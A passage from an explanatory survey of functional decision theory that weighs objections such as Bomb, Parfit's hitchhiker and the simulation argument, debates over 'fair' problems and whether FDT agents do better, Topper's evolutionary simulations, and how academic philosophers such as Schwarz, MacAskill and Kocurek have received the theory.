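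Demski thinks that every decision problem should be stated with a definite process that puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across everything the process can produce. In Bomb, the process includes the predictor, who leaves the Left box empty for almost everyone who would take it. If the predictor were perfect, nobody who takes Left could face the bomb. Without a predictor, when the agent simply has to choose between burning and paying $100, an FDT agent pays like everyone else.

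MacAskill thought that judging choices by earlier probabilities would lead to silly mistakes. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but found the opposite after tasting both, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answers that even by her earlier probabilities, the best policy was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, because no one was predicting her choice, but it doesn't help with Bomb, where the policy with the best prospects requires an act that the agent can see will kill her.

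### Paying for what one already has

Parfit's hitchhiker gives the defenders a better argument. As several commenters on MacAskill's essay pointed out, Guaranteed Payoffs forbids the hitchhiker from paying the driver once she is safely in the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to reject the principle, at least as a rule without exceptions.

Giving it up doesn't commit anyone to taking Left, though. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because the driver correctly predicted that she would. The agent in Bomb who takes Left has gained nothing from her willingness to do so, because the predictor mispredicted her choice. One could consistently hold that people should accept a loss in return for benefits they have received, but not for benefits they merely had a good chance of receiving. An FDT agent doesn't make this distinction, because she averages over all the cases together.

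*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) includes a case that belongs in the same category as the hitchhiker case but still looks terrible for FDT. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no further benefit. He wakes her only if he predicts that she would, and he is right 99.9% of the time. She values being awake much more than a leg, so according to FDT, she should cut it off thirty years later.

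Nearly everyone with this policy wakes up and has to carry it out, so the situation can't be dismissed as rare. As in the hitchhiker case, the benefit comes first, and the sacrifice that follows can't affect it. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg needs to explain the difference. She might say that $1,000 is little compared with a life, but losing a leg is also a small loss compared with decades of being awake, if she values them as the story says. She might say instead that the hitchhiker made a promise to a man who helped her. I think most people favor paying for that reason, and if so, the hitchhiker case gives FDT less support than its defenders suppose.

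### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some defenders of taking Left argue that an agent who sees the bomb may be the predictor's simulation, an argument LessWrong readers had already made about counterfactual mugging. If she is someone who takes Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent finds a bomb only once in 10^24 cases. Taking Left in the simulation burns nobody and saves the real agent $100.

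The 2026 essay gives two answers to this. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows she isn't the simulation. Second, decision theorists usually assume that agents are self-interested, so a simulated agent would have no reason to care what happens to the real one.

The first answer is weaker than it looks. If the agent can tell that she is conscious and chooses differently because of it, a simulation without consciousness would predict her choice poorly, and the predictor therefore couldn't be so reliable.

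The second answer raises a harder problem, which a commenter more familiar with UDT had already described under MacAskill's essay. Suppose the agent cares only about herself, whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. If she is the real person, taking Left will burn her. So she should take Right. A UDT agent can't have values like this, because her utility function scores whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". In effect, she has to care about her copies as much as about herself. The commenter thought this was fine for an AI, since nobody needs to build one with selfish values, but a real difficulty for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values.

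Another commenter objected that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. The first commenter replied that the selfish person could accept this and still say that taking Right was rational, since she hadn't bound herself. The first commenter didn't know how to answer her without showing that such selfish values are mistaken, and the second agreed that Right would be rational for her.

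### Good dispositions and bad acts

The selfish person's reply is very close to what MacAskill and other critics say about all these cases. They agree that it may be good to be someone who would take Left or refuse blackmail, but deny that this makes the act itself rational. Parfit said something similar about the man who takes a drug to resist a robber.

In what MacAskill calls global causal decision theory, we assess acts, characters, rules and dispositions directly by their expected effects. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. He doesn't think this makes anything both rational and irrational, because it is the act of cooperating that is irrational and the disposition behind it that was rational to have.

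Nuclear deterrence shows why someone might want to distinguish being willing to retaliate from actually retaliating. One commenter argued that a government that always did what was best from its present position would never strike back after a nuclear attack, so its enemies would have no reason to fear retaliation. This is a good argument for seeming willing to retaliate, or even for being willing, but a much worse one for killing millions of people after deterrence has failed.

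Schwarz describes another way to get the useful disposition, which is to change what the agent wants instead of her theory of rationality. If she is proud and vengeful, and would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit, CDT itself recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

Demski replies that separating the levels clarifies the argument for FDT without defeating it, because a CDT agent would still often want a different procedure for her future decisions and an FDT agent wouldn't. He thinks the best procedure should carry out the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. MacAskill sees no need for the levels to match. For example, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, since people who calculate tend to do it badly.

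Heighn and a critic called Omnizoid debated the same point on LessWrong after a 2023 article attacking Yudkowsky. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn responds to the objection that the bomb is already in the box by saying that the agent makes her decision twice, once in her own head and once in the predictor's simulation. This is a fair description of the usual case, but if she takes Left after the simulation took Right, the two decisions differ, and only one of them can be hers. Although Heighn's reply explains why a policy of taking Left usually works, which nobody had denied, it doesn't explain why she should stick to that policy on the one occasion when it has failed.

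*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that everyone accepts that one-boxers do better on average, but that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not what kind of agent to be. A commenter there proposed dropping the word "rational" and asking what the agent is trying to achieve. The commenter thought the choice was easy if FDT makes her better off on average and CDT only lets her call herself rational. But the agent looking at the bomb can also justify taking Right without using the word, because she wants to stay alive and taking Right achieves that.

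The 2026 essay returns to this distinction and argues that FDT's supporters must rebut it, or else their case assumes that a beneficial disposition always produces rational acts. The essay also mentions defenders who object to saying that the agent burns herself "for no benefit", since her policy had a large expected benefit. It replies that by the time she acts, she knows there are no benefits still to come. In the comments, a reader who otherwise supports the LessWrong theories called Bomb a tough example and disliked the suggestion that the agent changes the past. The same reader thought that someone who rejects FDT as it stands could still find important ideas in it, though the essay's title doesn't encourage readers to look for them.

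### The premise in dispute

Critics and defenders of FDT agree that people who would take Left do better on average, that the agent should bind herself to Left in advance if she can, and that once the bomb is in the box, taking Left will only hurt her. They disagree about whether the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen, given everything the agent now knows. Critics accept this premise, and Guaranteed Payoffs follows from it. Defenders reject it and hold that an act is rational if it belongs to the policy that looked best before the agent made her observations.

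Demski explains the difference using games. A strategy is optimal if it does best when judged from the start of the game. It is subgame-optimal if it also does best when judged from every later point, including points the player will almost never reach. Critics of FDT require strategies to be subgame-optimal, while a UDT agent aims only for an optimal one.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't assume CDT, though one commenter on MacAskill's essay complained that it does. EDT agents obey it too, and someone who takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem can consistently accept it, since she can't see what is in the box. But the principle does assume that acts should be judged by the agent's current probabilities, which is the premise in dispute, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that premise. Demski's standard also assumes an answer to the dispute, because it judges acts by earlier probabilities.

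The disagreement also has little to do with subjunctive dependence. An agent could use FDT's graph and still update on what she sees. She would take one box in the original Newcomb's problem and cooperate with her twin, but she would also take Right in Bomb and pay Schwarz's blackmailer his dollar. However, she would refuse to pay the driver once she reached the city, so a driver who could foresee this would leave her in the desert.

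## Do agents who follow functional decision theory do better?

FDT's defenders often answer objections like these by pointing to results. Hitchhikers who would pay the driver get out of the desert, and good predictors rarely blackmail people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it looks odd to refuse a blackmailer who has already made the threat, but their main case for FDT is that agents who follow it do better. They claim that in every fair problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate, FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT, and often better. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do in it, not on which theory she follows. They have no proof of the claim, but they say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

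### What makes a problem fair?

Without the word "fair", the claim would be false. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else, and an FDT agent could do nothing about it. Or the mind reader could pay people who she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so punish FDT agents for what they would do in a different problem. Anyone can construct a problem like this against any theory, so no theory does best in every problem.

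Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is different because the payoff doesn't depend on how the agent reaches her decision. Someone who predictably takes one box because of her horoscope gets the same million as someone who does it because of FDT.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem that their definition of fairness doesn't handle well. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, so the problem seems fair. But Fiona always does what her copy does, so she always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to turn a problem aimed at one theory into the matching problem aimed at another, or whether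 a matching problem always exists. Their defense also risks circularity, because if a problem counts as unfair on the grounds that FDT agents are bound to lose, the fact that they never lose a fair one is only weak evidence for FDT.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what it means for the payoff to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her act is evidence about the payoff, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which she can't affect. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

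### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argued from results long before FDT existed, taunting two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Gibbard and Harper answered that a good predictor who pays for irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Joyce agreed. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise his defence, refraining from smoking in the lesion problem is clearly irrational, and taking one box is irrational for the same reason, so we shouldn't think less of an agent who is poor because her situation punishes rational dispositions.

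Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a reply to EDT agents, who do badly in the smoking case. FDT agents smoke and also take one box, so the analogy with smoking doesn't show a flaw in their theory. A critic who says that Newcomb's problem rewards FDT agents for being irrational has to assume that taking one box is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. He had hoped one-boxers would at least agree that a predictor could pre-reward irrationality, whatever rationality turned out to be. He concludes that they needn't, but his argument for this works against his own side.

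Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million dollars only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. If it is taking both boxes, then taking both is evidence of a million and also brings the extra thousand, so EDT recommends that. If EDT ranked the choices equally, neither would be irrational, and the predictor would never leave a million. Taking both boxes would then be better by $1,000, so EDT wouldn't rank them equally. The predictor can't keep his promise in any case. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

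The same argument seems to work for FDT. If a reliable predictor models the agent's procedure and offers a million for some choice in the problem at hand, the offer makes FDT recommend that choice. The predictor can deny an FDT agent the money only by basing the reward on something other than this choice, or by making sure that no choice of hers earns it, as the owner of Fiona's copy does. This is probably the best way to understand the claim about fair problems. It doesn't persuade causal theorists, who never thought that an agent should choose an act because someone has already rewarded people for choosing it.

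Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* turns the taunt against one-boxers. He imagines people who care only about today's money. Taking two boxes gets them $10 more today than taking one, and it also happens to get them $1,000 tomorrow. The two-boxers end up richer and make fun of the one-boxers. But the extra $1,000 had nothing to do with why they chose two boxes, and the payments could just as easily have favoured the one-boxers. On the other side, the dialogue *Newcomb University* describes experts in avoiding electric shocks who keep sticking their fingers into special outlets and getting shocked, while children, animals and first-year students are safe, which makes it hard to keep calling the first group experts.

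### Did everyone have the same chance?

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), gives the causal theorist's answer using a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and gets rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer because the observer gave him better opportunities, and he still wastes $1,000 every time he plays. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans each player's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He thinks this property plays the same role as blue eyes, so the one-boxers' wealth isn't evidence of whether they chose well.

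An FDT agent would agree about Bluecomb and take both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on how she decides. She would disagree about the brain scan if the property is part of how her brain carries out her decision procedure. Calling that property an "opportunity" assumes that it is outside her control, like her eye colour, which functional decision theorists deny.

Wells thinks that wealth can still be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and he designed a problem to show EDT failing under those conditions. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then forecasts what the player will do and sets a light:

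- If the box holds the cheque and she forecast that the player would take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and she forecast that the player would pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light.

The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, which Wells assumes for simplicity, these are the average results for players who look:

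| | Light on | Light off | All players who look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

If an EDT agent sees that the light is on, paying for the box is good news, because anyone who pays and sees the light on must have the cheque. If the light is off, paying is still better news than not paying, so she would pay $3,000 whatever she saw. She knows in advance that she would lose $2,000 on average this way, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which leaves her $1,000 poorer on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents had an even chance of the cheque, so Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer because she chose badly.

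FDT does as well as CDT here. The contents of the box don't depend on the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent has no reason to pay for the box or to avoid the light.

Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that Wells hasn't presented a decision problem in which his claim is true. According to Ahmed, the example can be read as four different decision problems, and followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

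The table helps explain how people could disagree about this. Among players who see the same light, whether on or off, those who pay for the box do better than those who don't. Yet people who pay do $3,000 worse overall, because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free see it on three quarters of the time. Whether paying does better therefore depends on whether we compare people who have seen the same light or everyone who plays. Preston Greene has defended what he calls "success-first" decision theory, which starts from how well a theory's followers do. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene observes that standard theories give a special status to the moment of decision. Someone who puts success first still has to choose the moment from which to measure it.

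### The same situation or a whole life

Schwarz similarly argues that among people in exactly the same situation, CDT agents do better than FDT agents. In mechanical blackmail, people who would refuse to pay lose slightly less on average than people who would pay. But among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better. CDT agents also do better among people who see two full boxes or face MacAskill's bomb.

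Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to consider how an agent's dispositions affect which situations she gets into, as an engineer would have to do to build an agent that did well over its lifetime. But whether FDT agents do better then depends on the environment, and an engineer who expected someone to punish them would build something else. Schwarz also concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice rational.

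In Procreation, one of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He would much rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. The case doesn't involve a predictor or anyone who punishes FDT agents.

Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 80, and not existing 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 50% chance that he would never have been born. An FDT agent doesn't update on the fact that he exists, so he values the recommendation to have children at 80 and the recommendation against it at 0.5 × 100 = 50. He therefore has children and gets 80. A CDT agent reasons that his father's choice is in the past, so he stays childless and gets 100. Since both agents exist, the CDT agent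 has the better life.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is inconsistent, because if the father faced the same choice, so did the grandfather and everyone before him, and this can't go back forever. The commenter also argued that if all the predictions are perfect, most cases in which FDT does worse are logically impossible, since nobody who would refuse a blackmailer ever gets a letter. Schwarz replied that he never meant the predictions to be perfect. He would rather test theories across a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. For Procreation, he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

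FDT agents do better in Procreation if each agent's father follows the same theory as his son, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to treat the copy of Fiona. The CDT agent's father then stays childless, so the CDT agent never exists, which is the worst result by his own preferences. But this changes Schwarz's problem, in which the father follows FDT whatever the son does. A defender of FDT also can't dismiss Procreation as unfair just because the payoff depends on someone else's choice, since that is also true of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, which counts as one of FDT's successes.

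Just as pride can lead a CDT agent to refuse a blackmailer, Schwarz thinks concern for others can lead her to cooperate. Suppose two clones under arrest get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If one clone cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, she adds the two sentences together:

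| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |
| Stay silent | 10 years | 2 years |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so even a CDT agent stays silent. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved these problems this way, and if he wanted to build an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never comes up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to come up often for computer programs, which are easier to copy and predict than people. A proud agent also suffers for her pride when a blackmailer misjudges her, just as an FDT agent suffers for her policy, although the proud agent at least gets something she wants.

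### What is doing better?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they measure. Sometimes they say that FDT agents get more utility. At other times, they appeal to the average result if an agent faced one problem repeatedly, or to how well an FDT agent does in worlds other than her own. He also finds it unclear whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures.

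The best procedure for reaching a goal can differ from the standard that defines success. In chess, checkmate wins the game, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who remembers not to bring her queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would get an agent the most utility over her life, and then judging acts by whether they fit that procedure. If so, FDT isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT.

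MacAskill doesn't think FDT wins as a procedure either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from their children. MacAskill answers that what he would want for a daughter depends on the facts. If a long-dead predictor had filled her boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he had seen inside them and she hadn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, since she would get an extra $1,000 whatever was there. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. He adds that no real person could do the calculations that these theories require at every moment, so the best procedure for her would be a collection of rough rules.

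MacAskill prefers global causal decision theory, which assesses dispositions separately from acts. He can therefore accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about which sort of person does well, without accepting FDT's verdicts on acts.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several theories and was partly vague by design. He thinks "gets the most utility" has a clear meaning for UDT, namely that the agent's policy has the highest expected value by the probabilities she started with. This measure is precise, at least for problems with one player and no uncertainty about logic, but UDT is bound to win on it because UDT tells the agent to choose the policy that scores highest on it. An EDT agent can equally say that she always does best by the probabilities she has when she acts.

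The LessWrong post *Coherent care* goes further than Demski and rejects the kind of compromise MacAskill offers. It argues that an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with a continuous purpose, so a decision problem shouldn't be treated as a single moment of choice. A person who resolves to keep a promise and then breaks it seems to have failed at something, even if each step looked best at the time. This view makes it more natural to judge policies than single choices, but it doesn't tell us which policy a person should follow after learning that her policy has gone wrong.

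### Evolving populations

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to answer part of this question with computer simulations. He created a population of different types of agents, had them play a game many times, and let the types that scored well multiply while the others died off.

In Topper's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, 3,000 agents faced a predictor that was right 99% of the time, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. An FDT agent expects 9,910 per game and a CDT agent expects 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. Topper then ran six simulations with random prizes and a predictor accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly took over in three of them. FDT agents also take both boxes when the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too close together, so in some runs FDT and CDT agents make the same choice.

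The simulation's results could be known in advance. Wells points out that nobody needs to test whether one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem, because it follows from the description. Lewis could accept the results and still defend two-boxing, since he already agreed that one-boxers end up richer.

Topper's prisoner's dilemma is more interesting because the agents play against each other. Mutual cooperation pays each player 7 and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, Cooperators who always cooperate, and Defectors who stand in for CDT agents. Before each game, a player receives a signal of the opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate if the signal says "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the average scores are:

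- FDT agents: 6.8
- Defectors: 6.1
- Cooperators: 3.1

Each generation played 100 rounds. Then 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% changed to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population, even in runs with random payoffs and when the signal was right only about 65% of the time. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents.

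When CDT agents started with about 90% of the population, FDT agents eventually won, but only with mutation, meaning random changes of type. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. FDT agents only began to cooperate with one another when the two groups were roughly equal in size. Until then they behaved just like CDT agents, so mutation, rather than better decisions, seems to have made them more common.

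In a third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out when they estimate the average, which he admits makes them rather shallow. A CDT agent can expect others like her to guess what she guesses without thinking that her guess causes theirs. If the CDT agents did this, both they and the FDT agents would guess 20, which would be exactly right.

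The prisoner's dilemma result has a similar weakness. An agent with no decision theory who cooperated with anyone who seemed to be of her own type would also score 6.8. Topper can reply that FDT agents work this rule out for themselves and drop it when it stops benefiting them. He also thinks the signals are realistic, because people can read each other's intentions a little, for example in poker.

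However, his agents can't fake their signals the way people can. Suppose a few defectors looked like FDT agents as often as real ones do. In a population made up almost entirely of FDT agents, a real one would score 6.7 per game and an impostor 9.4. The impostors would multiply until they made up about 44% of the population, at which point the FDT agents would calculate that they would score higher by defecting and start defecting too.

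## How have academic philosophers received these theories?

Few academic decision theorists have written about FDT at length, and hardly any accept it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill observes that many people in the LessWrong community take FDT and its relatives very seriously while academic decision theorists don't. He adds that academics had said little in public about why, and he could point to only one exception. He wrote the critique after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that a quick, informal note might help to explain the disagreement.

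### From forum posts to a journal

For years, philosophers who followed the journals had little chance of coming across these theories. Dai proposed and then repaired UDT in LessWrong posts, and Yudkowsky's account of TDT was a manuscript from his own institute. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* traces Dai's idea to an email he sent in 2006 to a mailing list about theories of everything. Some of the later work was even harder to find. Dai described a further version, UDT2, on a private mailing list in 2011, and a problem that Drescher posed there in April 2010 became public only when Slepnev posted it more than a year later. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also published Daniel Hintze's 2014 paper comparing CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT.

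FDT got further in academic philosophy. Soares and the academic philosopher Levinstein wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* and listed it for the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published the revised 30-page version in May 2020.

Soares and Levinstein softened their claims slightly before publication. In the 2017 abstract, they wrote that CDT and EDT both face "fatal counterexamples", but they dropped "fatal" from the 2020 abstract. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a blog post announcing the first version, FDT gained more utility than all earlier theories in every problem in the paper. In the published abstract, Soares and Levinstein claim only that FDT agents can outperform the others in some circumstances, such as when accurate predictors are around.

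Yudkowsky and Soares had less success with their longer paper, which they posted online in October 2017. They submitted it to a philosophy journal, and Schwarz refereed it after they had revised it once. He advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz found their decision understandable because the paper still had serious problems after the first round of changes.

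### The referee's complaints

Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception in *On Functional Decision Theory* because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers. He separates that question from whether the theory is true. Referees often recommend publishing papers whose conclusions they reject, and Schwarz says that he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers.

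He thought the paper made a significant point but did not meet his other three standards: clarity, correct placement in the existing literature and coherent arguments for its main claims.

One of Schwarz's complaints about clarity concerns what the agent is supposed to imagine. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the box that might have held a million is empty. In ordinary English, we would say that if the agent took only that box, she would get an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though she would get a million. If they mean this, Schwarz says, FDT is a version of CDT with an unusual view of the word "if", because many causal theorists already define an act's value by what would happen if the agent did it. Yudkowsky and Soares would then need an argument for their view of "if", and the wealth of one-boxers doesn't provide one because it has no bearing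 on what an English sentence means.

Elsewhere, "Functional Decision Theory" asks instead what would happen if FDT *recommended* taking one box. Schwarz thinks the paper should use only this question. The two questions can't be the same, because FDT's supposition leads to a situation in which there is no blackmailer to refuse, and an ordinary "if she refused" can't do that.

A careful rewrite could have fixed this, since the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give is already built on the question Schwarz prefers.

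He complains that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals, Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", and that the paper mentions neither. Soares and Fallenstein, both MIRI researchers, had credited Gauthier in 2014, so the omission of Gauthier probably wasn't due to ignorance. But a philosopher who read only the later paper would have thought it was presenting an old idea as new.

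Schwarz was harder on the paper's treatment of its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares write as though everyone agreed that both CDT and EDT go wrong. Schwarz doesn't know of any case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed would say the same about EDT. Ahmed's case of the random coin, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against CDT, doesn't persuade most causal theorists. Defenders of EDT such as Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that EDT would give the wrong advice in a medical case like the smoking lesion only if the case were very unusual.

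Schwarz also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mistaken about EDT. They repeatedly say that an EDT agent who is certain she'll do something has to do it, presumably because she can't condition on alternatives that have a probability of zero. Schwarz answers that many people, from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov to the philosopher Alan Hájek, have denied that conditional probabilities are undefined in such cases. Even if they were, he doesn't see why an option with an undefined value should lose to one with a definite value. This objection affects the argument for FDT, not just its presentation, because if Schwarz is right, an EDT agent who is sure she will take both boxes can still consider taking one, as the FDT agent Fiona can.

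Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. He points out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he denies that the editors rejected it because its authors were outsiders.

### How many philosophers accept FDT?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* puts the number of academic decision theorists who adopt FDT at "literally zero". The original figure was one, because the author assumed that Levinstein believed the theory he had defended in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The author then added a correction saying that Levinstein doesn't believe it.

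Levinstein's support seems to have been qualified for some time. An undated profile on his department's website at the University of Illinois, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent of FDT "on some days". Under the 2026 essay, a commenter who is evidently Levinstein said it had been reasonable to count him as a supporter because he had coauthored a paper arguing for FDT, but that the count should reflect his actual view. He was also surprised by how many people in the LessWrong community considered FDT a mature theory. He has continued to work on decision theory, and the University of Illinois' *Recent Publications* page lists two papers on the subject that he published with Yoaav Isaacs in 2024, one of them about EDT.

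The essay cites no survey to support its figure of zero, which is hard to verify. The figure may also leave out philosophers who work at AI companies, some of whom may favour a version of FDT. But if the one academic philosopher who argued for FDT in a leading journal doesn't hold it, the true number of adherents is probably very small.

Philosophers who take one box in Newcomb's problem don't necessarily support FDT. EDT also recommends taking one box, and it is much older and has well-known academic defenders. A one-boxer who follows EDT would refrain from smoking in the lesion case and would take both boxes if she could see that both were full. FDT recommends smoking in the first case and leaving the visible $1,000 in the second, so a poll about the original problem doesn't show how many one-boxers support FDT rather than EDT.

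The 2026 essay argues that experts may well be wrong when they refuse to discuss an idea, but are usually right when they write papers explaining why they reject it. It says philosophers' response to FDT has been more like the second case, so FDT's supporters must explain why nearly all the experts reject a view that appeals to many beginners.

Most of the detailed criticism has appeared outside the journals, in posts by Schwarz on his blog and MacAskill on LessWrong. MacAskill warned that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he wasn't much of a decision theorist. Both posts make serious arguments, but there are only two of them and neither was refereed. Philosophers probably ignored the theories more often than they criticized them. Being ignored is weaker evidence against a theory than being criticized, because philosophers ignore most new theories, good and bad.

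### Help from a causal theorist

The philosopher Kocurek took up FDT's hardest problem in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper in the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium. He is a causal decision theorist and doesn't accept FDT's verdicts, but he grants them for the sake of argument and asks whether FDT needs to suppose something impossible, and whether it would matter if it did.

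Kocurek thinks the impossibility comes from how the phrase "my decision algorithm" is read. Suppose last week's winning lottery number was 4,812. The winning number could have been odd, because a different number could have won, but 4,812 itself couldn't have been odd. In the same way, an agent who supposes that "my decision algorithm" returns "one box" may be supposing that she had a different algorithm, which is possible. She supposes something impossible only if she means the particular function she in fact uses, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares, and later Soares and Levinstein, mean by the phrase.

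The two readings are equivalent only for an agent who, whatever output she imagines, remains certain that she would still be using the same function. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. People rarely meet it because they have little insight into how they make decisions. He allows a few exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced by a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended.

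Kocurek says that on the reading that avoids impossibility, FDT still recommends taking one box, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus. If the agent had used an algorithm that takes both boxes, a predictor with reliable information about her would have noticed. He doesn't discuss the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where this reading faces the same difficulty as Schwarz's suggestion that the agent should suppose she is a certain kind of person.

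The easier reading also helps least with artificial agents, the case for which MIRI most wanted a theory. Such an agent might be able to read its own source code and so be certain which function it runs. Kocurek accepts that, for an agent with that certainty, FDT has to deal with impossible suppositions directly.

He thinks it can, because philosophers have already developed several ways to reason about them:

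- Some extend the usual account of "what if" questions, on which we look at the possible worlds most like our own, by adding impossible worlds.
- Others extend causal graphs by adding nodes for facts that couldn't have been otherwise. This comes closest to FDT's own graphs.
- Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the words mean.

Kocurek uses the third approach to answer Schwarz's worry that an agent's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes something impossible. His example is an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false. She may be less than certain of "A or not A", which seems to break the rules of probability. But the rules are written in the theorist's language, and her "not" differs in meaning from his. If the theorist describes her state of mind using his own "not", all the rules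 hold. Likewise, someone who supposes a contradiction can use its words in a nonstandard sense, and a theorist who keeps track of the two senses can still give her ordinary probabilities.

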